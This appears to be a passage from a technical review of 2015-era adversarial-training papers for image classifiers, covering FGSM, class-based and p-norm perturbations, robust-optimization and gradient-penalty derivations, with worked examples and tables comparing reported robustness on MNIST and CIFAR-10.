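The max-norm version is FGSM. The paper omits both minus signs, so its formulas as printed would make the network more confident in the right answer. The experiments must have used the correct direction, since accuracy drops sharply under the attack.

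The class-based perturbation looks for the shortest way to change the label. For another class j to catch up with y in the linearized network, the perturbation has to satisfy

(Tⱼ − T_y)·r ≥ α_y − αⱼ

(The paper prints this inequality reversed, so r = 0 would satisfy it.) The left side is at most ‖r‖ times the dual norm of Tⱼ − T_y. The shortest r therefore has length (α_y − αⱼ)/‖Tⱼ − T_y‖_*, where the star marks the dual norm. Under the Euclidean norm, it points along Tⱼ − T_y. The algorithm computes this perturbation for every wrong class, picks the shortest, and rescales it to length ε.

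The two can disagree. Suppose an input has two features and the network gives the correct class A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1, with gradients T_A = (−0.3, −0.1), T_B = (0, 0.2) and T_C = (0.3, −0.1). For a Euclidean budget of 0.25, the linearized probabilities are:

| Perturbation | A (correct) | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | A |
| Loss-based, (0.237, 0.079) | 0.421 | 0.416 | 0.163 | A |
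| Class-based, (0.177, 0.177) | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.135 | B |

The loss-based perturbation lowers A's probability more, but some of that probability goes to C, which doesn't help the adversary. The class-based perturbation lowers A's probability slightly less but changes the label.

On a standard LeNet (a small convolutional network) trained on MNIST, the class-based perturbation consistently did slightly more damage than the loss-based one, and both did much more damage than FGSM at the same Euclidean length. The comparison with FGSM is not quite fair, because FGSM's direction is best for a max-norm budget and the experiment measured length in the Euclidean norm. The abstract's claim of an attack "empirically stronger than existing approaches" therefore holds for perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm.

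The class-based perturbation needs a gradient for every class, so on MNIST or CIFAR-10 it takes ten times as much computation as the loss-based one. Huang and colleagues trained only on loss-based perturbations, citing a lack of time, and kept the stronger class-based attack for testing.

### Two later relatives of the class-based attack

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), also from November 2015, uses almost the same formula to look for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label. Its method also linearizes the classifier, computes the distance to each wrong class and moves towards the nearest, but it then linearizes again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Huang and colleagues' class-based perturbation is essentially the first step of DeepFool, applied to probabilities and scaled to fit a budget. The similarity between the formulas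 does not show that either group borrowed from the other.

DeepFool's results suggest that the extra steps are worthwhile. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, FGSM needed perturbations roughly four to five times as large as DeepFool's. Part of that difference arose because FGSM used a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, while DeepFool fitted the perturbation size to each image. But DeepFool was five to six times slower on most of these networks.

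In a second related paper eight years later, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that an adversary should not maximize the training loss at all. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With ten classes, suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class at 11% and every other class at 10% or less, so the label is still right even though the loss is about 2.2. Another perturbation leaves the correct class at 49% and one wrong class at 51%, which makes the label wrong with a loss of only about 0.7. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the second, which is the adversarial example.

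Robey and colleagues therefore give the adversary and the learner different objectives. For each wrong class j, the adversary finds the perturbation that maximizes the network's output for j minus its output for the correct class y. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. The outer minimization still uses cross-entropy, which is a sensible substitute for the classification error because it is an upper bound on that error, up to a constant factor.

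Huang and colleagues had reasoned along similar lines to Robey and colleagues. They wrote that when the training loss is a surrogate for the misclassification rate, the adversary can reasonably keep using the misclassification rate itself. The adversary and the learner then have different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum, although Huang and colleagues did not call it that and never trained a network this way. The parallel is an interpretation. Robey and colleagues cite the 2015 paper, but they list it among the methods that "subsequently" built on the formulation by Mądry and colleagues, although it predates that formulation by more than a year.

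Experiments by Robey and colleagues suggest that training on the class-based attack would have improved the 2015 results modestly at best. On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255, they tested networks against APGD, a stronger variant of PGD. At the best point in training, their method reached 44.3% accuracy and ordinary PGD training reached 44.4%. By the end of training, PGD training had fallen to 42.6%, while their method was still at 44.1%.

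### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues generated a separate set of adversarial images for each network, using that network's gradients. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the class-based attack, the most damaging of their attacks on every network.

| Network and Euclidean budget | Ordinary training | Goodfellow's method | Huang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers, 1.5 | 97.7% / 7.4% | 99.1% / 83.6% | 99.0% / 86.2% |
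| MNIST, LeNet, 1.5 | 99.1% / 50.1% | 99.4% / 90.4% | 99.3% / 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 85.0% / 41.0% | 85.6% / 73.4% | 86.4% / 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, 0.5 | 88.7% / 73.8% | 88.6% / 75.4% | 89.0% / 75.9% |

The 7.4% in the first row exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training, because the undefended network has 100 units in each hidden layer and the two defended networks have 500. The comparison between the defended networks is fair in this respect, and the gap of 2.6 points is too large to be explained by the choice of the 10,000 test images. But Huang and colleagues report only one figure for each method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

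Huang's method improves most clearly on Goodfellow's with LeNet, where it lowers the error rate under attack from 9.6% to 3.7% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the methods differ in two ways. Huang's trains only on perturbed inputs, and it uses Euclidean perturbations, as the test does, while Goodfellow's published method uses the sign of the gradient. The matching norm does not explain the whole gap, because Huang's method also did better against a sign-based attack, with 98.6% accuracy to 97.6%. Still, the experiment cannot separate the two causes, because it does not include a version that changes only one of them.

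The MNIST budget is also small for its time. A sign-based perturbation of Euclidean length 1.5 changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.05, while Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25.

Huang and colleagues also tested every network on a fixed set of adversarial images, which they say they built by applying the loss-based attack to the ordinarily trained network. That network should therefore score the same on the fixed set as it does against the loss-based attack. But on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, it scored 76.9% on the fixed set and 42.0% against the attack, and both MNIST networks show a similar mismatch. Perhaps the fixed images came from a different training run. In any case, the fixed set is not a good measure of worst-case robustness.

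### The undefended network that looked robust

In the last row of the table, a network with batch normalization scored 73.8% under attack without adversarial training and 75.9% with Huang's method. Batch normalization alone raised accuracy under attack by almost 33 points, and adversarial training then added about two.

Later measurements strongly suggest that the attack does not work properly on networks with batch normalization, rather than that batch normalization makes networks very robust. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 results for a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The 20 defended networks, published between 2019 and 2024, average 76.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Taken at face value, the 2015 result would put an undefended network within three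 points of that average.

The budgets are comparable because the pixel scales are nearly the same. Huang and colleagues subtracted 117 from each pixel value and divided by 256, so the range from black to white has a width of almost exactly 1, as on RobustBench. They also cropped the images from 32 × 32 to 28 × 28 pixels. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 allows about 14% more change per pixel when spread over the smaller image, which should make the attack slightly more damaging.

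So the 73.8% almost certainly reflects a weak attack. The evidence is indirect, since it compares different networks under different attacks, and a multi-step attack on the original network would settle the question. But *RobustBench* (2020) reports that evaluations tend to overestimate robustness in this way, and that AutoAttack lowered almost all the published figures in a large study.

If the attack overestimates the robustness of the undefended network, it may do the same for the defended ones. The 75.9% is an upper limit on that network's true robust accuracy, and the half-point lead over Goodfellow's method in the same row is small enough to be noise. The MNIST results are also upper limits because they come from the same one-step attacks. The experiments support a narrower claim, that training on perturbed inputs makes a network much harder to fool with a single linearized step, with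 little loss of clean accuracy.

### Perturbing a hidden layer

Huang and colleagues also tried moving the adversary inside the network. They treated the lower layers as producing a representation of the input and the upper layers as classifying it, and let the adversary perturb the representation:

minimize over both parts: Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ c of ℓ(N_cla(N_rep(xᵢ) + rᵢ), yᵢ) ]

N_rep is the lower layers and N_cla is the upper ones. The algorithm runs the input through the lower layers, perturbs the result using the gradient of the upper layers, and finishes the forward pass from there. It then updates both parts using the gradient at the perturbed representation.

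This did poorly. On MNIST, the two-layer network reached 64.6% accuracy under the class-based attack, compared with 86.2% when the adversary perturbed the pixels. On CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, it reached 57.4%, and 83.2% on clean images. The undefended network with batch normalization did better on both measures and on every other test set in the comparison.

Huang and colleagues' explanation was that a small change to the pixels causes a much larger change in the representation, so the same budget does not suit both. Training on the hidden-layer objective can also lower the worst-case loss without making the network any more robust to changes in the image. For example, multiplying the representation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's answers on clean images unchanged, but reduces the effect of a hidden perturbation of length c to a tenth of what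 it was. The ordinary objective does not allow this because pixels have a fixed scale.

The idea came back in the 2020s as latent adversarial training of language models, which uses an objective of the same form. It has a practical advantage for language models that it lacked for images, because an adversary cannot move a word slightly along a gradient but can change the model's internal activations, which are lists of numbers, by any amount.

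## What did the local-stability paper add by using robust optimization?

Shaham and colleagues, at Yale, wrote down the same objective in the same month as Huang and colleagues, but they wanted to explain why training on adversarial examples improves accuracy on ordinary test images. Two earlier groups had found this improvement, and nobody had a theory of it. They tried to supply one by deriving adversarial training from robust optimization. They compare adversarial training to dropout, which practitioners used because it worked, before Wager, Wang and Liang connected it to ridge regression.

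The local-stability paper also cites the older results on the lasso, ridge regression and support vector machines that Goodfellow and colleagues had left out. Its objective is slightly more general than Huang and colleagues', because the uncertainty set can be any set around the training point, not only a norm ball. Several existing training methods can therefore be described as one method with different uncertainty sets.

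Shaham and colleagues suggest that test accuracy improves because many test points lie close to training points of the same class, so a network that is right throughout each training point's neighborhood will also be right on more test points. They assume this closeness and do not measure it. The derivation therefore shows what adversarial training approximately minimizes, but whether minimizing it helps on clean images remains an empirical question.

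### One step up, one step down

Shaham and colleagues call the exact inner maximization intractable in general. They also consider it impractical to fully solve either the maximization or the minimization in every round, so their algorithm takes one step of each. As in Huang and colleagues' training loop, it moves each input in a small batch to the point in its uncertainty set where the linearized loss is highest, then takes one gradient step on θ using only the moved inputs.

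Each pass through the data takes about twice as long as in ordinary training, as with any one-step attack. On CIFAR-10 the networks converged in about as many passes as ordinary training needed, so total training time also roughly doubled.

For uncertainty sets where the linearized problem has no simple solution, the paper suggests using L-BFGS (a general-purpose optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients) or projected gradient descent (PGD). This resembles later PGD training but differs from it because PGD would maximize only a linear approximation of the loss, ignoring the real loss's curvature.

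When perturbations are bounded in the max norm, the ascent step is FGSM. Shaham and colleagues conclude that Goodfellow's method is a special case of theirs, which is strictly true only if the loss on clean examples is removed from Goodfellow's mixed loss.

### What the choice of set does

Different choices of norm ball give the three linearized attacks described earlier. The attack that limits the sum of the absolute changes alters only the pixel where the loss has the steepest slope. Shaham and colleagues found MNIST images that their network misclassified after they changed that one pixel.

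If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, one pixel may not have room for the whole budget. The best linearized attack then changes the pixel with the steepest slope as far as it can and uses the rest of the budget on the pixel with the next steepest slope. With three black pixels (value 0), slopes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a budget of 1.5, the attack raises the first pixel by 1 and the second by 0.5.

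In their most original choice of set, the adversary may pick only points that lie within a Euclidean distance r of x and on a manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Handwritten digits fill only a tiny part of the space of all 784-pixel images, and a common assumption is that real images lie near such a surface. For small r, the surface is nearly flat around x, so its tangent plane at x can approximate it.

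Now split the gradient g into a part Πg that lies in the plane and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to g·δ when δ lies in the plane. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = r·Πg/‖Πg‖₂

and it raises the linearized loss by r‖Πg‖₂. For example, let g = (3, 4, 12) and let the tangent plane contain the first two axes. An adversary with the full ball gains 13r, mostly by moving along the third axis. On the manifold it can only move in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gains 5r.

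This resembles the manifold tangent classifier, which Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011. Their method estimates the tangent directions with an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs), then adds this penalty to the training loss:

β Σ_u (u·∇o(x))²

Here o is the network's output, β sets the strength of the penalty, and u runs over a basis of the tangent plane. If the basis vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the sum is the squared length of the gradient's projection onto the plane. Both methods penalize slopes along the manifold and ignore slopes that lead off it, and Shaham and colleagues call them analogous. They differ in that Rifai's penalty is squared and uses the gradient of the output, whereas the adversary's gain is unsquared and uses the gradient of the loss.

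Training on the manifold set does not flatten the network along the third axis in the example, and an attacker who ignores the manifold can exploit the network's sensitivity along that axis. Shaham and colleagues tested only the three norm balls, not the manifold version.

### Convex methods with guarantees

Shaham and colleagues say their algorithm is closely related to two earlier methods for robust convex problems. Both alternate between finding the best decision and finding the worst data, and both have proofs.

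*Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes a method that keeps a list of scenarios, starting with the expected data. Each round finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints under every scenario on the list, then runs a "pessimizing oracle", which is any procedure that searches for the worst data for a given decision. If that data violates a constraint, the method adds it to the list. The method stops when the worst violation is below a tolerance V.

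To see why this terminates, suppose the oracle finds a violation larger than V. Every later decision has to satisfy that scenario. If the constraints change by at most G per unit of distance, every later decision must be more than V/G away from the current one. All the decisions the method visits are therefore at least that far apart, and only so many such points fit into a bounded region. With n decision variables and a region inside a ball of radius R, there can be at most (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ of them. (Mutapcic and Boyd print RG/V in place of 2RG/V, because they use the diameter of the packed balls as the radius.)

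In practice it is much faster. Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about 10 rounds, and 20 for a design with 40 antennas.

Very little of this applies to training a neural network. The bound is exponential in n, which for a network is the number of parameters. The proof also needs an exact oracle and an algorithm that keeps every bad scenario. Shaham's algorithm linearizes the search and discards each adversarial example after one step, so later parameters don't have to handle it. Mutapcic and Boyd acknowledge that an inexact oracle underestimates the violation, so the final decision may not satisfy the robust constraints.

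Mutapcic and Boyd include a version of FGSM in their list of inexact oracles, more than five years before Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to images. When each uncertain quantity has its own range, they suggest moving it to the top of the range if the corresponding slope is positive or zero, and to the bottom if it is negative. This differs from FGSM only in how it treats zero slopes. They note that it maximizes the first-order approximation and recommend it as a possible starting point for a local search. They also mention running local searches from several random starting points, which is much the same idea as PGD with restarts.

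*Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to the single ascent step. In each round, its first method moves the data one projected gradient step uphill from its position in the previous round. A solver then finds the best decision for that data. The method returns the average of all the decisions. If D is the width of the uncertainty set and G now bounds the slope with respect to the data, about (GD/τ)² rounds guarantee that the average violates no constraint by more than 2τ. The number of rounds does not depend directly on the dimension.

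That guarantee requires the constraint functions to be convex in the decision and concave in the data. Even logistic regression fails the second condition, since its loss is convex in the input. A neural network's loss is generally neither convex in the weights nor concave in the input.

Averaging also fails for networks. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the two units changes the list of parameters but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped lists makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

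Unlike the method of Ben-Tal and colleagues, Shaham's algorithm also restarts each perturbation from the clean input, and it takes only one descent step where they solve the whole problem. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) later gave a method for convex problems that replaces both full solutions with gradient-type steps that take little computation.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between an exact attacker and an exact learner can fail even for a linear classifier. For example, a feature might average +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, while the adversary can shift it by up to 0.25. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the averages to −0.15 and +0.15, and the learner retrains and makes the weight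 negative. The adversary then shifts the averages to +0.35 and −0.35, and the weight turns positive again. With enough features like this one, training never converges.

Balcan and colleagues assume that the learner retrains completely between attacks. Taking one small training step between attacks instead has an advantage. For a linear model with exact worst-case inputs, these steps descend the convex worst-case loss, and they converge if their size shrinks at a suitable rate.

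### Accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial images

Shaham and colleagues trained a baseline network for each dataset in the ordinary way. They attacked it with one linearized step in each of the three norms and collected images that it classified correctly before the attack and misclassified afterwards. This gave 1,203 adversarial images for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10. They then retrained the networks with their algorithm, once for each norm.

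| Norm used in training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, fixed set | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| Sum of absolute values | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| Euclidean | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| Max norm | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The baseline scores 0% because the set contains only images it misclassified. A second network with ordinary training and different starting weights would probably get some of these images right. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 79.96% comes from adversarial training. The ranking of the norms is also uncertain, because the set mixes images from all three attacks and a different mixture could favor a different network.

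More importantly, a fixed set of adversarial images tests the retrained network on the baseline's weaknesses, because the attack followed the baseline's gradients and the retrained network has different ones. Results from Mądry and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 86.0% on images that a seven-step PGD attack had made for an ordinarily trained copy. When the same attack used the network's own gradients, accuracy fell to 50.0%, and with 20 steps to 45.8%. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the same direction on MNIST, with 98.47% accuracy on images made for the clean model and 94.94% under direct attack.

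Shaham's best CIFAR-10 network still misclassified 35% of the images in this lenient test.

### The grey image

Shaham and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks directly, using FGSM with a range of budgets. At every budget they plotted, the retrained networks did better than the baseline. But Mądry and colleagues point out that one of the reported results, 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, cannot be the true robust accuracy.

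If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversary that can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has to give every image the same answer, which is right for at most about 11% of the MNIST test images, the share of the most common digit. A measured accuracy of 70% therefore means that the attack missed most of the successful perturbations.

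FGSM could not have found the grey image, because it moves every pixel by the full 0.7. A black pixel ends at 0.7 or −0.7 and a white one at 0.3 or 1.7, so neither can land on 0.5. The grey image lies in the interior of the uncertainty set, which a one-step attack with this fixed step size does not reach. If every pixel moves towards the opposite extreme, the result is a faint but legible negative of the digit, and a network can learn to read such negatives by training on them.

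The 70% figure is an extreme case, and the objection does not show that the networks lacked robustness at small budgets.

### Did clean accuracy really improve?

All six retrained networks made fewer errors on clean images than their baseline. On MNIST, the best one made 67 errors in 10,000 test images, against 91 for the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the best one made 864, against 921. These are small differences between single training runs, although the MNIST gain is consistent with what Goodfellow and colleagues had found.

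Later researchers mostly found the opposite. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks with multi-step PGD and measured clean accuracy at several max-norm budgets:

| Dataset and budgets | Ordinary training | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 98.99% | 97.37% |
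| CIFAR-10: 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 86.54% | 79.57% |

Some loss of accuracy on clean images is unavoidable at large budgets. Once the adversary can produce the grey image, no classifier has better worst-case accuracy than one that gives every image the same label, and such a classifier is useless on clean images. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that adversarial training of linear models ends in a constant classifier when the budget is large enough. The budget at which clean accuracy starts to fall is still an open question.

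Tsipras and colleagues built a simple model in which it begins well before that point. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary that can shift each feature by up to 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and its sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. They proved that in this case any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

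With a budget of 0.01, the mean of the weak features drops only to 0.02. Its sign is still right 97.7% of the time under attack, so a robust classifier can keep using it. This fits the MNIST results, where clean accuracy rose slightly at the smallest budget and fell at the larger ones.

When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a small part of the data, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. With few examples, an ordinary network picks up accidental patterns, and adversarial training acts as a regularizer. As the dataset grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

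Adding clean images to the training batches recovers some clean accuracy but reduces robustness. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), a network trained only on adversarial images reached 62.3% accuracy on clean images and 39.2% under a 2,000-step PGD attack. With an equal share of clean images added, the figures were 78.0% and 20.9%.

The budget and the amount of data together explain the MNIST gain fairly well, but the CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile. Tsipras and colleagues lost 2.6 points with a budget of only 2/255, while Shaham and colleagues gained 0.57 points. Shaham and colleagues do not state their training budget, which may have been very small. Their one-step attack was also weaker, which makes it easier for the network to retain fragile features.

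The baseline may also have been poor. Shaham and colleagues trained without the mirror-image flips that normally enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set, and any regularizer can help more without them. The published accuracy for this type of network without flips was 91.3%, half a point above their baseline and almost the same as the accuracy of their best adversarially trained network. The CIFAR-10 gain is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training improves clean accuracy.

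## How does the worst case become a penalty on the gradient?

The robust least-squares problem can be rewritten without the adversary by adding a penalty on the weights. Lyu and colleagues showed that a similar result holds for a neural network once the loss is linearized, with the penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

They start from the same min-max objective as the other two papers of November 2015, but measure the budget in any p-norm:

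‖δ‖_p = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

The p-norm is the sum of absolute values when p = 1 and the Euclidean norm when p = 2. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum and the p-norm approaches the max norm.

### One formula for every p-norm

The linearized adversary has to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, limits how large it can get: g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The gain is therefore at most ε‖g‖_q, and the q-norm is the dual norm. For any p between 1 and infinity, this perturbation reaches the limit:

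δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

This follows from p/(p−1) = q and 1/(p−1) = q − 1. Summing |δᵢ|^p over i gives ε^p, so δ uses exactly the budget, and summing δᵢgᵢ gives ε‖g‖_q.

Putting this gain back into the objective gives, for each training example,

minimize over θ: L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖_q

The budget again sets the strength of a penalty, but this penalty differs from one example to the next because it depends on how steep the loss is at each input.

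As p goes to infinity, the exponent 1/(p−1) goes to zero, every coordinate moves by the full ε, and the formula becomes FGSM. As p goes to 1, the exponent grows without limit and only the coordinate with the steepest slope still moves. For p = 2, the perturbation points along the gradient. Here are the results for the logistic regression example, with a budget of 0.25:

| p | Perturbation | Penalized loss | True worst-case loss |
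|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.25, 0) | 0.293 | 0.313 |
| 2 | (−0.224, 0.112) | 0.303 | 0.329 |
| 10 | (−0.241, 0.223) | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| Infinity | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.338 | 0.387 |

Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2, which they called standard gradient regularization, to either extreme. The penalty for p = 1 affects only the steepest slope, and the penalty for p = infinity treats some directions in input space differently from others.

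Ten years later, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used values of p above 2 in one-step training. It reports that robustness improves as p rises, until it suddenly collapses (catastrophic overfitting). As a remedy, it proposes choosing p according to how many coordinates the gradient is spread over.

### The link to Gaussian noise

For p = 2, Lyu and colleagues also worked out the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. They approximated H by ggᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. The loss at the perturbed input is then about

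L + ε‖g‖₂ + (ε²/2)‖g‖₂²

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to every coordinate. On average the first-order term cancels, and the loss rises by about ε²/2 times the sum of the diagonal entries of H. If H equals ggᵀ, that sum is ‖g‖₂², so the noise produces the same second-order term as the adversary. Lyu and colleagues concluded that their method approximately includes the effect of training with Gaussian noise.

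This is true only of the second-order term, which is the smaller one. In the logistic example, it is 0.005, while the first-order term is 0.102. The noise also has to be much larger than the adversary's perturbation to have this effect. On MNIST's 784 pixels, noise with standard deviation ε has a length of about 28ε, while the adversary's perturbation has length ε.

The approximation of H is also poor for confident models. In logistic regression, the true Hessian is ggᵀ multiplied by c/(1 − c), where c is the probability of the correct label. That factor is 4.5 at the example input, where c is 82%, and 99 when c is 99%. The error arises because the approximation treats the model's probabilities as linear functions of the input. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard version, which treats only the raw scores as linear and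 is exact for logistic regression.

### A penalty or a perturbed input?

Under the max norm, the penalty in the logistic example is 0.25 × (0.365 + 0.182) = 0.137. The true worst-case loss is 0.049 higher than the penalized loss, because the loss curves upward as the margin shrinks.

The derivation therefore gives two ways to train. One adds the penalty to the loss at the original input and minimizes the sum, 0.338. The other moves the input to (0.75, 0.75) and minimizes the actual loss there, 0.387.

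Lyu and colleagues called their method "gradient regularization", but they trained at the perturbed input. They computed δ, added it to x and took an ordinary training step there. With p = 2 this is the training loop of Huang and colleagues, and with the max norm it is that of Shaham and colleagues, so all three 2015 papers trained their networks in nearly the same way. Later descriptions sometimes miss that Lyu and colleagues trained at the perturbed input. For example, Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, say that the method adds a soft penalty term and contrast it with adversarial training.

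The two methods can differ a lot on a model that bends. Suppose the example model has a hidden unit that switches on when x₁ falls below 0.8, so that the total is

2x₁ − x₂ − 10·max(0, 0.8 − x₁)

At (1, 0.5) the hidden unit outputs zero, and the penalized loss is still 0.338. FGSM moves the input to (0.75, 0.75), where the hidden unit is on and the weight of −10 raises the loss to 0.576. Training at that point changes this weight, but training with the penalty does not, because neither the loss nor its gradient at (1, 0.5) depends on the weight.

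### Results on clean and noisy images

Lyu and colleagues mainly measured test error on clean images. They used maxout networks with dropout, trained with and without perturbations of p = 2:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | With p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ignoring the layout of the pixels | 0.94% | 0.78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.45% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 12.93% | 12.28% |

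The convolutional network's gain on MNIST is six images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The other two gains, of 16 and 65 images, are consistent with the small improvements that Goodfellow and colleagues found.

The evidence that p = 2 is better than FGSM is weak. FGSM training gave 0.84% on the first task in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment and 0.41% on the second. The difference on the second task is two images.

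Lyu and colleagues tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the test images. At a standard deviation of 0.3, their training method reduced the first MNIST network's error from 2.42% with ordinary training to 1.29%, and the convolutional one's from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10 the error hardly changed (16.88% to 16.80%). They did not test the trained networks against any attack, including FGSM.

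### Rare by chance, easy to find on purpose

Lyu and colleagues thought the danger from adversarial examples was overstated, because such examples almost never arise by chance. If Gaussian noise has the same typical length a as an adversarial perturbation, it is spread over d coordinates, so its standard deviation along any single direction is only a/√d. To produce the adversarial example, the noise would have to reach length a in one particular direction, which is √d standard deviations. For MNIST that is 28 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷².

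They also measured the effect on a softmax classifier, which is logistic regression for more than two classes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised its error rate by at most 0.07 percentage points. They concluded that the claimed danger to machine-learning models was "over cautious".

This argument works for random noise, but an adversary computes the gradient and moves along it, so it does not matter how rarely noise would go in that direction.

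Lyu and colleagues tested random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 784 pixels, which has a length of about 0.28. For the least regularized softmax classifier, they also searched along the gradient for the shortest perturbation that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and its average length was 0.27. So random noise of roughly this length causes about 7 extra errors per 10,000 images, while an adversary limited to the same length could cause errors on around half of them.

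### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun penalized the input gradient in neural networks in the early 1990s, although Lyu and colleagues later believed that theirs was the first general method for doing so in complex models. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes Drucker and LeCun's method, double backpropagation, which adds a multiple of ‖g‖₂² to the training loss. One backward pass computes g, and a second computes how the penalty changes with the parameters.

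Drucker and LeCun wanted networks that did better on new data, and had no adversary in mind. Lyu and colleagues' contribution was to derive a penalty from the worst case, which determines its norm and coefficient. Drucker and LeCun, however, trained networks with the penalty.

Their penalty is squared, while the one derived from a fixed budget is not. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, show that a squared penalty also corresponds to an adversary, one that may make a perturbation of any size s but has s²/(2κ) subtracted from its gain. With a linearized loss, the net gain is s‖g‖_q − s²/(2κ), which reaches its maximum of (κ/2)‖g‖_q² at s = κ‖g‖_q.

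### DataGrad

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, found a way to train with the penalty without computing second derivatives. Their method, DataGrad, computes the ordinary parameter gradient at two nearby inputs and uses the difference. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute slopes, the second input is x + φ·sign(g), where φ is a small step size. This is an FGSM input. The parameter update then follows

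(1 − λ/φ)·∇L(x) + (λ/φ)·∇L(x + φ·sign(g))

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

If λ = φ in this formula, the clean term vanishes and only the perturbed input remains, as in the three papers of November 2015. If λ = φ/2, the result is Goodfellow and colleagues' equal mixture of clean and FGSM inputs. Ororbia and colleagues therefore argue that all these methods optimize the DataGrad objective.

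Strictly, that holds only when φ is very small. In the logistic example with λ = φ = 0.25, a step of size 1 changes the weights by (0.241, 0.241) under the formula and by (0.249, 0.193) under the exact gradient of the penalized loss. Experiments by Ororbia and colleagues also suggest that the size of φ matters. They tested networks on MNIST images that FGSM had altered by 0.1 per pixel using the gradients of an unregularized network. With λ fixed at 0.01, accuracy was 55.2% for φ = 0.01, 85.8% for φ = 0.05 and 94.3% for φ = 0.1. Changing φ should have made little difference if the penalty alone were responsible, so much of the benefit probably came from training at a point well away from x.

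When they attacked each network with its own gradients, DataGrad reached 83.7% accuracy and ordinary training 10.8%. These were again one-step attacks.

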